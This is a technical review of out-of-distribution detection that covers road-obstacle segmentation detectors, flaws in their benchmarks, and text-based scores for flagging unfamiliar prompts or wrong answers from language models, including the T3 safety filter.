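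Pasting objects into test images can also mislead developers of density models. The best version of the flow scored 78.9% on one set of Fishyscapes images with objects pasted from the web. Three months later, with new objects and more realistic blending, it scored 41.9%.

A ratio helps with these problems, as Li and colleagues' bell-curve example suggested. UEM, one of the strongest methods in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, uses stand-in unknown objects to estimate a second distribution, p_out, and scores each input by log p_out(z) − log p_in(z). An input that is rare under both distributions does not get a high score just for being rare.

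PixOOD also uses a ratio, but needs no stand-in objects. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works. For each class c, it reduces a patch of the image to two numbers: the class's logit, and the distance to the nearest of 1,000 typical examples of that class. It then computes a ratio r_c, which is high when those two numbers are normal for the class and low otherwise. The final score is:

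s = 1 − max_c F_c(r_c)

F_c(r_c) is the share of familiar patches of class c whose ratio is no higher than r_c. If the best-matching class gives 0.02, only 2% of that class's familiar patches looked at least as odd as this one, and the score is 0.98. A threshold on this score therefore has a fairly concrete meaning, unlike a threshold on raw density.

Density scores can work on any feature vector, with or without a list of classes, so they are among the easier scores to try on text.

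### Re-synthesis

Re-synthesis methods redraw the scene from the network's labels. If the network labels a mattress "road", a generator trained on street images draws asphalt there. Comparing the drawing with the photograph then reveals the mattress.

The comparison is harder than it sounds, because a map that only says "car" does not specify the colour. The generator may draw a blue car where the photograph has a red one, and subtracting one picture from the other would flag it. SynBoost therefore compares the photograph x and the drawing r through the layers of a separate image network:

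V(x, r) = Σ_i (1/M_i) ‖F_i(x) − F_i(r)‖₁

F_i is the output of layer i, and M_i is the number of values in that output. Later layers respond less to colour and more to what an object is. SynBoost feeds this difference, together with softmax uncertainty, to another network that makes the final map. A later method, DaCUP, reconstructs only the road, which is easier than reconstructing a whole street. Zhao and colleagues report that interest in this family of methods has since declined.

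### Outlier exposure

The scores above can all run on a network that has seen only familiar data. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. Developers cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes scenes. They then train the network to behave differently on the pasted pixels:

L = L_seg + λ·L_out

L_seg is the usual segmentation loss on familiar pixels, and λ sets how much the pasted ones matter. A method called Maximized Entropy pushes the network to be unsure about them, in effect with:

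L_out = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

The training loss is lowest when the network gives all K classes equal probability. With 19 classes, each gets about 5% and the loss is 2.9. If the network gives one class 97% and splits the rest evenly, the loss is 6.1. After training, ordinary softmax entropy becomes a much better out-of-distribution score. Other methods train the network to produce lower logits on pasted objects, or add an extra class for them.

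Training with stand-ins for unknown objects works only if they teach the network something general. Shoeb and colleagues worry that networks will overfit to them, and note that little research has examined how the choice of objects affects the result. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, argue that pasted objects mainly teach a network to notice foreign texture. A traffic cone has the same familiar texture at the roadside, where it is harmless, and in the middle of the lane, where it is not. They made more than 6,000 training images by moving objects already in Cityscapes scenes onto the road. Their detector, which also has a new attention module, reached 96.6% on the anomaly track, the highest in their comparison. It reached 90.6% on the obstacle track, several points behind the leaders, so context seems to usefully supplement texture rather than replace it.

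### Mask-based scores

Mask2Former, a segmentation network, proposes whole regions and classifies each of them, instead of labelling every pixel separately. Each region i has a mask m_i, which gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a set of class probabilities p_i. These include a "void" option for regions that match no known class. A pixel's score for class k adds up the contributions of all the regions:

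q_k = Σ_i p_i(k)·m_i

If a region's mask value at a pixel is 0.95 and its probability of being road is 0.95, the region adds 0.90 to that pixel's score for "road". The class scores don't have to add up to 1, unlike softmax probabilities, so they can all be low, either because no mask covers the pixel or because the masks that cover it are mostly "void".

RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this into an OOD score:

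RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1, however many masks overlap. With three classes, a pixel with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 gets −(0.72 + 0.10 + 0), or about −0.82. A pixel with scores of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 gets about −0.20, and this higher value marks it as less familiar. If the network rescaled the second pixel's scores to add up to 1, they would become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which would hide the fact that every class was a poor match.

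RbA works without outlier exposure but works better with it. A similar method, UNO, trains an extra class on stand-in objects and adds that class's probability to the usual softmax uncertainty. Both methods need a list of known classes that a pixel can fail to match, so neither has an obvious counterpart for prompts.

### Results on the obstacle track

Shoeb and colleagues collected results for 25 detectors on the obstacle track. These are some of them, all in percent:

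| Method | Type of score | Stand-in outliers | AUPRC | FPR95 | Object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Mask-based | Yes | 95.12 | 0.08 | 57.44 |
| UEM | Likelihood ratio | Yes | 94.38 | 0.10 | 43.30 |
| UNO | Mask-based | Yes | 93.19 | 0.16 | 77.65 |
| LR | Likelihood ratio over regions | Yes | 92.00 | 0.20 | 78.40 |
| PixOOD | Density and distance | No | 88.90 | 0.30 | 50.82 |
| RbA | Mask-based | No | 87.85 | 3.33 | 50.42 |
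| Maximized Entropy | Softmax entropy | Yes | 85.07 | 0.75 | 48.51 |
| DaCUP | Re-synthesis | No | 81.50 | 1.13 | 46.01 |
| Image Resynthesis | Re-synthesis | No | 37.71 | 4.70 | 8.38 |
| Maximum softmax | Softmax | No | 15.72 | 16.60 | 6.25 |
| PEBAL | Energy | Yes | 4.98 | 12.68 | 5.54 |
| Dropout | Disagreement | No | 4.88 | 50.31 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble | Disagreement | No | 1.06 | 77.20 | 1.28 |
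| Embedding Density | Normalizing flow | No | 0.82 | 46.38 | 2.31 |

An image on this track has about 810,000 pixels of clear road, and an average obstacle covers roughly 2,000 pixels. At the threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, RbA falsely flags about 650 road pixels per image on average, and maximum softmax flags about 135,000.

The ranking changes when methods are scored by object instead of by pixel. RbA leads on pixels, but LR and UNO have much higher F1 scores on objects. LR uses features from Segment Anything (SAM), a large model that outlines whatever object a user points to, so the regions LR flags tend to follow real objects. But an object gets no mask unless a prompt points to it, which may explain why LR's FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is 100%. If more than 5% of the obstacle pixels have no mask, LR can't catch 95% of them at any threshold without flagging the entire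 road.

Newer methods have improved only slightly on the best earlier results. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) report an AUPRC of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on the obstacle track, without using stand-in outliers. Mu and colleagues list another recent method, MultiShiftSeg, at 95.3% and 0.07%. Zhao and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.02% for S2M, which draws boxes around suspicious areas and has SAM outline the objects inside. These differences are so small that the obstacle track is no longer much help in judging which leading method is best.

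### Where the gains came from

The clearest evidence that stand-in outliers help comes from tests that change little else. Shoeb and colleagues trained the same network with and without them. Without them, softmax entropy had an AUPRC of 42.7% on the obstacle track, and outlier exposure raised it to 81.5%. For RbA, outliers raised AUPRC by seven points and cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. But PEBAL also trained on stand-in outliers and had an AUPRC of only 5%, so training on them doesn't guarantee good detection.

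SAFe's result shows that a detector can now work without training on outlier examples. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows this to a lesser degree, since its method comes close to outlier-exposed methods on the obstacle track without retraining.

The second source of improvement is large pretrained image models. SAFe takes its features from DINOv3, a family of models trained on a huge number of unlabelled images, and leaves those models unchanged. Delić and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters by training a single flow on different ones. For one network design, the average AUPRC over three validation sets was 51.9% with features learned from ImageNet labels and 68.7% with DINOv3 features. Similarly, *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds features from a model of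 images and text to a mask-based detector, which raises the detector's AUPRC on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound from 46.0% to 69.5%.

This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a network trained only to separate known classes may never learn what distinguishes an unknown one. A model trained on a vast range of images is more likely to have learned such differences. Its training images also very likely included mattresses. The objects in these tests are therefore missing from the class list and the flow's training data, but perhaps not from the training data of the model that supplies the features.

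Better features also seem to help on unfamiliar roads. Delić and colleagues tested detectors trained on Cityscapes on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark. On its still images of obstacles, RbA had an AUPRC of 76.1% and an FPR95 of 68.9%, while SAFe had 93.8% and 1.7%. The two methods differ in several ways, so better features may not explain the whole difference.

The third source is reasoning over regions. SAFe divides the image into segments with SAM3, a recent version of Segment Anything, and averages the OOD scores within each segment. It then uses SAM3 to find everything that matches the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" or "sky", and gives those pixels the lowest score in the image. When Delić and colleagues added the same two steps to PixOOD, its AUPRC on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound rose from 40.6% to 73.1%.

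For SAFe itself, the two steps raised AUPRC on those images from 60.4% to 81.3%, but FPR95 worsened from 2.5% to 11.0%. A plausible reason is that SAM3 sometimes counts a small obstacle as part of the road. The obstacle then gets the lowest possible score, however unusual its features are, so the map can look clean even when an obstacle has been missed.

### What the gains cost

Outlier exposure makes the network slightly worse at segmentation, its main job. The usual measure is mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between predicted and true pixels by their union for each class, then averages the results over classes. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, Maximized Entropy lowered it by 1.6 points and RbA by 2.5. Some older methods lowered it far more. The dropout network in the Fishyscapes tests scored 73.8%, compared with 80.3% for the original. Even a two-point loss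 matters because it affects every frame, and most frames contain no unknown object.

Developers can avoid the loss by freezing the segmentation network and training a separate detector beside it, as UEM does. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two outputs can then conflict. The detector may flag an area where the segmentation map shows only road, and the planning software has to choose which output to use.

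SAFe is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time. The SAM3 steps account for three quarters of the delay. Re-synthesis is slow for a similar reason, since the system has to segment the scene, redraw it and compare the result with the original image before it can produce a score.

De Martino and colleagues ran PixOOD with a small DINOv2 model on a computer designed for vehicles and got about four frames per second, against a target of 25. Much of the delay came from running the final scoring step on the CPU. Moving that step to the GPU raised the speed to 16 frames per second, and compiling the whole system for the GPU at lower numerical precision raised it to 75.

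The small model still had an AUPRC of 87.5% on LostAndFound, but only at full resolution and with scoring limited to the road area. The speed of 75 frames per second is for images 640 pixels wide. On a railway dataset, reducing the width from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered AUPRC from 43.6% to 39.5% and raised FPR95 from 30% to 37%. Lower resolution is likely to reduce detection most for small and distant obstacles, which a car needs to detect early at higher speeds.

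## What the road benchmarks leave out

The best detectors now have near-perfect pixel scores on the obstacle track, but Chan and colleagues warn against treating those scores as a guarantee of safety. They write that their datasets are far too small to represent every kind of unknown object. The scoring rules and the way researchers make the test images cause other problems.

### Only the road counts

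Because the obstacle track scores only the road area, a detector can flag every tree and shopfront without lowering its score. The benchmark supplies the outline of the road, which a car would have to find for itself. Shoeb and colleagues point out that finding the outline usually takes a second network, and that the detector then only has to separate the road surface from whatever is lying on it. Some methods, including LR and DaCUP, rely on this setup. The second network's mistakes never affect the benchmark score. If its outline excludes a mattress lying on the road, the detector will not check the mattress.

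The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* treats gaps along the road's outline as possible obstacles. But if the network labels a mattress as "road", the outline has no gap for the method to find.

Chan and colleagues' results give some idea of how much the road outline helps. They ran ten detectors on two sets of LostAndFound photographs, scoring only the road in one set (about 15% of all pixels) and most of the scene in the other (81%). Eight of the ten had a higher false-alarm rate (FPR95) on the second set. The rate rose from 4.6% to 30.9% for SynBoost and from 9.7% to 37.7% for Maximized Entropy. The two sets contain different images, so the road outline may not explain the whole difference.

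### Small regions disappear

On the obstacle track, the default scoring procedure deletes every flagged region that covers fewer than 50 pixels before it counts objects. Chan and colleagues based this limit on the sizes of the labelled obstacles, but the smallest obstacle they list covers only 18 pixels, so a detector that flags exactly those pixels gets no credit for finding it.

The filter also hides many false alarms. At an overlap cut-off of 50%, Maximized Entropy missed 177 of the 388 obstacles with or without the filter, but removing it raised the number of false alarms from 158 to 758. The detector's average F1 score fell from 54.2% to 30.3%. A carmaker could reasonably use a similar filter, since this one reduced false alarms without causing any more missed obstacles. But a very small region may also be a distant object, and detectors already miss small obstacles most often.

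### The threshold comes from the answers

The object counts depend on the threshold for the score map. By default, the benchmark uses whichever threshold gives the detector its best pixel-level F1 score on the test images, which requires the test labels. Someone setting a threshold for a real car has few labelled unknown objects to work with.

Chan and colleagues also tried other thresholds on six detectors. For counting objects, the default threshold was usually close to the best one, and at worst 4.1 points below it. This shows that the default suits the test images, but a developer without the labels could end up much further from the best setting. Shoeb and colleagues add that some detectors work well only within a narrow range of thresholds, which the benchmark doesn't show.

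*WZPlanner* (2026) gives an example from a related task, finding roadworks. In a simulated town outside its training data, a detector had an F1 score of 8% at 0.30, the confidence threshold it had learned in simulation. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 raised F1 to 36%, with no change to the model's predicted curves. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, and discovering that required labels from the new town.

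### Pasted objects resemble the training outliers

*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes how Fishyscapes creates some of its images by pasting objects from Pascal VOC, a photo collection, into Cityscapes scenes. Outlier exposure usually trains detectors on images made the same way with objects from COCO. Both can leave the same traces, such as sharp edges and lighting that doesn't match the street, so a detector may learn to recognize these traces instead of unknown objects. COCO also includes all of Pascal VOC's categories, so the detector may have trained on the same kinds of object it is tested on. Shoeb and colleagues left the pasted images out of their comparison because of the risk of overfitting.

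It is hard to tell how much this inflates scores, because pasted objects may be easier to detect anyway. Plain softmax, which involves no training on pasted objects, also did better on the pasted images than on real photographs. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025), which introduces a dataset of laser scans, notes that artificially added objects often have unrealistic sizes.

### Staged, simple and still

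Researchers can't safely leave obstacles on a busy motorway, so they stage the scenes themselves. Shoeb and colleagues say safety requirements make these scenes simple. On the obstacle track, road surrounds every obstacle, so a parked car is unlikely to hide part of one. Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the other scenes. Excluding them keeps the test focused on new objects, but it removes the conditions in which a driver might most need a warning.

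The images are also less varied than their number suggests. LostAndFound takes many frames from the same videos, and the 1,043 images in its NoKnown subset show only 12 settings. The obstacle track has 327 images from eight settings. A detector that mistakes one road surface for an obstacle will repeat the error in many images.

A car's camera captures an obstacle in a series of frames as the car approaches. Suppose a detector misses a box in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, it will miss the box in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 attempts. If it misses the box because grey cardboard looks like asphalt, it may miss it in all five. Tests on separate images can't distinguish between these cases. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) therefore introduces four video benchmarks, but *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for 3D scenes, still tests single frames.

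### Results change with the test set

LostAndFound-NoKnown should be the easier of the two main obstacle tests, because its images resemble Cityscapes. But several leading detectors do much worse on it. These are Shoeb and colleagues' figures, in percent:

| Method | AUPRC, obstacle track | AUPRC, LostAndFound-NoKnown | FPR95, obstacle track | FPR95, LostAndFound-NoKnown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, with outliers | 95.12 | 79.25 | 0.08 | 22.57 |
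| UEM | 94.38 | 81.04 | 0.10 | 1.45 |
| LR | 92.00 | 83.70 | 0.20 | 100.00 |
| PixOOD | 88.90 | 85.07 | 0.30 | 4.46 |

*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, 2024) explains LR's result. LR prompts Segment Anything with a regular grid of points, and a small object can lie between them. LR then treats the object as road by default, which happened to more than 5% of the obstacles. The paper has a dash for FPR95, where the later survey has 100. Placing extra points where the segmentation network is unsure might help, but LR would still miss objects that the network confidently labels "road".

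Such a failure barely lowers AUPRC. If a detector ranks 94% of obstacle pixels above every road pixel and gives the other 6% the same lowest score as the road, its AUPRC is about 94%. But catching 95% of the obstacle pixels would mean flagging the whole road, so its FPR95 is 100%. RbA gives every pixel a score, so its jump to 22.57% must have another cause.

### One rate, many kinds of error

Even a low FPR95 can be hard to interpret. At a rate of 0.08%, a road region of one million pixels contains 800 false-positive pixels per frame. These could form 16 false objects of 50 pixels each, any of which might make the car brake, or a single patch about 28 pixels across on a part of the road where it does no harm.

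The rate doesn't show how the errors are spread over the frames either, because the benchmark pools the pixels from all its images before computing it. A detector could make no errors in 99 frames and then wrongly flag 80,000 pixels, or 8% of the road, in the hundredth. Its FPR95 would be 0.08%, the same as that of a detector that wrongly flags 800 pixels in every frame, though the two could affect a car's driving very differently.

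### Attempts at repair

In *OoDIS* (2024), Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues relabelled three existing test sets so that every object counts separately, including objects as small as 10 pixels. Their main measure is average precision (AP), here the area under a precision-recall curve for whole objects. A prediction is correct if its overlap with a real object meets a cut-off, and they average the score over cut-offs from 50% to 95%.

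UGainS, the best of three methods, had an AP of 25.2% overall and 8.5% for objects smaller than 1,000 pixels. Mask2Anomaly's AP was 17.2% on the obstacle images, although its pixel-level AUPRC on the obstacle track is 93.2%. Part of that gap may come from the 85 difficult images that the relabelled set apparently brings back, which would explain why it has 412 images instead of 327.

AP is also stricter than driving requires. It penalizes a detector for merging a flock of sheep into one object or drawing a loose outline, though the car should stop in either case. Still, the methods missed most of the objects, which is a problem under any measure.

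Other researchers have tried to add bad weather. Real images are scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets, has only 101, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *ClimaOoD* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues used an image generator to make 10,230 training images and selected 1,200 for testing, with 93 kinds of unknown object in six weather and lighting conditions. They trained four detectors on the new images and tested them on four existing datasets. FPR95 improved in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but mostly by small amounts. For RbA on Fishyscapes photographs, for example, it fell from 3.97% to 3.52%.

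The same team tested the original detectors on the generated images. RbA had an FPR95 of 23% on city streets in clear weather, far above its 0.08% on the obstacle track. Bad weather raised FPR95 by only about one percentage point on average across the four detectors. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 7.8% to 11.0%, which doesn't match its detailed results. The setting mattered more than the weather. In clear weather, RbA's FPR95 was 20% on highways and 35% in tunnels. Weather may matter little to these detectors, or generated fog may be easier to handle than real fog. Anyone who both trains and tests on ClimaOoD risks repeating the problem with pasted objects, because the same generator made both sets.

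A benchmark presented in April 2026 compares nine detectors on simulated and real driving images altered with three kinds of weather and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based scores performed best and most consistently, with density-based scores close behind. Methods that reconstruct the image gave more variable results. Density-based scores may do better here than on the obstacle track because this benchmark tests whether a detector can detect changes to the whole image.

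### Little evidence about driving itself

None of these tests shows whether a detector makes a car safer. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how OOD segmentation affects planning, and they note that a car should respond differently to an animal than to lost cargo. A detector that only reports "unknown" doesn't indicate which response is needed.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) is one of the few works that use a monitor to brake the car. Braking when the monitor estimated a high risk of collision reduced collisions in simulation. But every simulated scenario was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary trip. Across four planning systems, objects that the system had failed to detect accounted for only 11–21% of collisions. If that holds on real roads, even a perfect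 detector of unknown objects would leave most collisions for other safety measures to prevent.

*Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests a monitor on 1,000 safe and 1,000 collision episodes, but collisions are much rarer on real roads. If a monitor catches 90% of collisions and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe episodes, about 95% of its alarms are correct on the balanced test. If only one episode in 1,000 leads to a collision, fewer than 2% of the same monitor's alarms are correct.

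### Checks for a test set of novel prompts

A test set for novel prompts could have all of these faults. Its developers can avoid them with the following checks:

- Test on everything the detector will receive. If another filter first selects requests for summaries, include that filter's mistakes.
- Choose the threshold and any clean-up rules on separate data, and fix them before scoring the test set. Hodge and colleagues also call for independent testers, who check a model before deployment.
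- Take the unfamiliar prompts from a different source than the stand-in outliers used in training. A detector trained on machine-translated French should face French that people wrote.
- Report results separately for new tasks, new conditions and both together, as *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does for road images. Use more than one test set for each.
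- Count independent cases. A thousand paraphrases of 12 prompts are closer to 12 cases than to 1,000.
- Count whole prompts instead of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), and give the number of false alarms per thousand ordinary prompts. A long, strange document should not outweigh a hundred short questions.
- Include whole conversations, so that the test shows whether a detector that misses the first unfamiliar message also misses the next five.
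- Keep unfamiliar prompts about as rare as they are in real use, or recalculate the share of correct alarms for that rate.
- Run the complete system with and without the detector, and compare how many wrong answers reach users and how many good ones the detector blocks.

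## Scoring how unfamiliar a prompt is

Most of the scores that researchers tested on road images have a counterpart for text. Perplexity corresponds to softmax confidence, and the ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to a text corresponds to a density ratio. Distances between embeddings, the vectors that a network computes from a text, correspond to distances between image features. None of these text scores needs a list of classes, which makes them suitable for prompts. However, they also vary with a text's length, style and source, often more strongly than with whatever the developer wants to detect.

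### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity summarises how well it predicted a text y of T tokens, given a prompt x:

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x))

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. If four tokens get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. The formula can also score a prompt, with x left out and the prompt's tokens used as y. A higher perplexity should mean a less familiar text.

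Perplexity is often no higher on unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) tested a model trained to summarise XSUM, a collection of BBC articles. The model's perplexity was lower on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* than on XSUM. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) note that such models commonly fail by summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that is probably easy to predict, so a useless summary can have a very low perplexity.

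Perplexity also detects some kinds of change better than others. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested two controlled changes, appending unrelated passages to texts and holding out more of the classes. Perplexity responded more to the added passages, and a classifier's confidence responded more to the missing classes. A perplexity detector may therefore be better at detecting an odd style than a new subject.

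### Comparing two language models

Skipping the division by T gives the raw likelihood, the product of all the token probabilities, which shrinks as a text gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.5 each have a likelihood of about one in a thousand, and twenty have about one in a million. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used long newsgroup posts as familiar text and short film-review sentences as unfamiliar text. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, so in nearly every pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar text, it rated the unfamiliar one as more likely.

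Their remedy uses two models: a general base model and a copy fine-tuned on the familiar texts. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_tuned(x)

Suppose the copy was trained on legal documents. On a contract, the base model gives each token a probability of 0.2 and the copy gives 0.4, so the ratio of base to copy over ten tokens is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. On a recipe, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, so the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Much of the effect of length cancels because both models score the same text. The base model roughly approximates the p(x|OOD) that Li and colleagues said a detector needs.

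The ratio's AUROC was 1.000 on the newsgroup test, but that test was easy. Reversing the raw likelihood would have given 0.992, so length alone nearly separates the two collections. The ratio reached 0.917 on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant in which the unfamiliar requests come from the same domain as the familiar ones. A method that also used the labels of the 150 familiar request types reached 0.982, so class labels still help when they are available.

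Short questions are harder to identify as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect general questions sent to MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics. Scoring only the question gave an AUROC of 0.13 on one set of yes/no questions. Letting MetaMath answer first, then scoring the answer given the question, raised it to 0.75. The answers showed that MetaMath was treating general questions as math problems. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it started calculating the percentage of states that have them. But for a model fine-tuned on law, scoring the answer given the question got only 0.13 on the same yes/no questions, while scoring the answer by itself got 0.89. A developer has to pick the right version for each model, which is difficult without examples of unfamiliar questions. The developer also has to let the model answer before the detector can flag anything.

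### Distances between embeddings

The Mahalanobis distance also works on text embeddings. If the familiar texts aren't divided into classes, it measures how far a new text is from the average of all of them. This can fail when the familiar texts form separate clusters. If half are recipes and half are contracts, the average lies between the two groups, so a text that belongs to neither can get the lowest score, meaning the most familiar. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring how far a new text is from the closest familiar ones.

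Both methods need one vector per text, but a language model produces one for every token. The usual solution is to average them, but this can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Hofmann and colleagues show this with a toy example in which every text has two tokens and every token has two features. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All of the averages are close to (0, 0), so the distances between them can't be used to separate the two kinds of text, even though their tokens don't overlap.

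AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, using a method called attention pooling. For a learned vector w, token z_s gets the weight

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_r exp(β w·z_r)

and β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point the same way as w. Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. In a familiar text, the token at (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, so the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with w is 1.93. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens have a product of 0 with w. They get equal weights, and the pooled vector is (0, 0). AP-OOD pools all the familiar training tokens in the same way, which also gives 1.93 here, and squares the difference. The familiar text scores 0 and the unfamiliar one 3.7.

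The real method learns many such vectors and adds up the squared differences. It learns them only from familiar text. One term in the loss makes the distances for familiar texts small, and a second stops the vectors from shrinking to zero. When β = 0 and there are as many vectors as features, the method becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarises XSUM articles, with four other collections as unfamiliar text, and on an English–French translation model, with eight. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar texts, so "missed" below is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector then accepts as well. Perplexity uses the model's output and the other methods use embeddings of the input. Deep SVDD is a method that trains a network to map familiar texts close to a single point. All figures are averages, in percent:

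| Method | Summarisation AUROC | Summarisation missed | Translation AUROC | Translation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.8 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.4 | 60.6 | 71.0 | 80.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4 | 39.7 | 71.0 | 80.5 |
| Deep SVDD | 91.6 | 27.8 | 69.7 | 83.1 |
| AP-OOD | 98.9 | 4.7 | 74.8 | 75.3 |

The biggest gain was on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, which are news, like the training data. The Mahalanobis distance missed 92% of them, and AP-OOD missed 13%.

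All the methods do poorly on translation, though AP-OOD does best. Even its better version, which uses embeddings of the output, missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts. Perplexity is more competitive here than on summarization. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because a sentence has only a few good translations, so uncertainty about the next word suggests a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries. The poor results may reflect training data so broad that legal and news text was not very new to the model. If so, the problem will be worse for a general chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues add that because chatbots are trained in several stages, it is unclear which distribution counts as familiar.

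### Detecting wrong answers with OOD scores

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat a language model's vocabulary as the missing class list. The model chooses each token from perhaps a hundred thousand classes, so a score designed for image classifiers can be computed at every step. They average the scores over the whole answer to predict whether it is a hallucination, which they define as any incorrect answer.

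One of their two scores measures how far the network's last-layer features z are from the point where a different token would win. For the chosen token ĉ and an alternative c, with logits f and weight vectors w, the distance is approximately

D(z, c) = |f_ĉ − f_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

If the two logits are 10 and 9, the ratio of their softmax probabilities is the same whatever the tokens are. But the distance is 0.5 if the tokens' weight vectors are 2 apart, and 2 if they are 0.5 apart. This could help with near-synonyms, if their weight vectors are similar, because a close choice between "big" and "large" is weak evidence about whether the answer is true. The other score measures how closely the direction of the features matches that of the chosen token's weight vector.

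Both scores need the average of the features over the training data, which only the developer can compute. Liu and colleagues instead use the point where the logits of all the tokens are as equal as possible. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, this point is the origin. On a commonsense exam, using it gave an AUROC of 66%, against 63% for an average estimated from the exam's own training questions. Comparing the chosen token with only the 1,000 strongest alternatives, instead of the whole vocabulary, had a smaller effect, raising the first score's AUROC from 68.2% to 69.2%.

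The two scores had AUROCs of about 66% to 78% across two small models and three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 62% to 73% for perplexity. They beat most methods that generate several answers and check them for agreement, and added only 2–3% to the time per token. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer is only a few tokens long.

These are useful gains for almost no overhead, but an AUROC of 76% still means that a right answer is scored as more suspicious than a wrong one in about a quarter of pairs. The method also doesn't determine whether the prompt was unfamiliar. It uses formulas from OOD detection to detect whether the model is wrong, which is what Guérin and colleagues wanted monitors to do.

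### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a method for scoring prompts themselves. T3 learns only from safe prompts and flags any that don't resemble them, whereas most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts.

Its main version uses about 40,000 safe prompts, mostly from public collections of instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly. Three text encoders turn each prompt into an embedding, scaled to length 1. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every safe prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest safe neighbours. The balls are small where safe prompts crowd together and large where they are sparse. Two measures describe where a new prompt falls:

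- Precision is 1 if the new prompt is inside at least one ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of safe prompts.

T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test:

- Recall is the share of the safe prompts that are inside this ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the ball contains any safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.

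Three encoders and four measures give 12 numbers per prompt. T3 fits a density model to the numbers from safe prompts. This model is either a mixture of bell curves or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. A prompt gets a high OOD score if its 12 numbers are improbable under the model.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that the measures differ, on average, when new prompts come from a different distribution. For example, if a share α of harmful prompts lies in regions where safe prompts never occur, the average precision of the harmful prompts tends towards 1 − α as the safe collection grows. This result applies to large groups of prompts and does not help detect the remaining harmful prompts, which lie among the safe ones and have a precision of 1.

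T3 is fast enough to use. Checking a small model's output every 20 tokens slowed generation by 6% on 5,000 prompts. The paper's headline accuracy result is an FPR95 (the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate) of 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social-media posts, compared with 75.2% for "the best baseline".

### What the T3 figures measure

The 75.2% is the result for DuoGuard, a specialised safety model. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter, does better in the paper's table, at 51.7%, but T3 still beats it by a wide margin.

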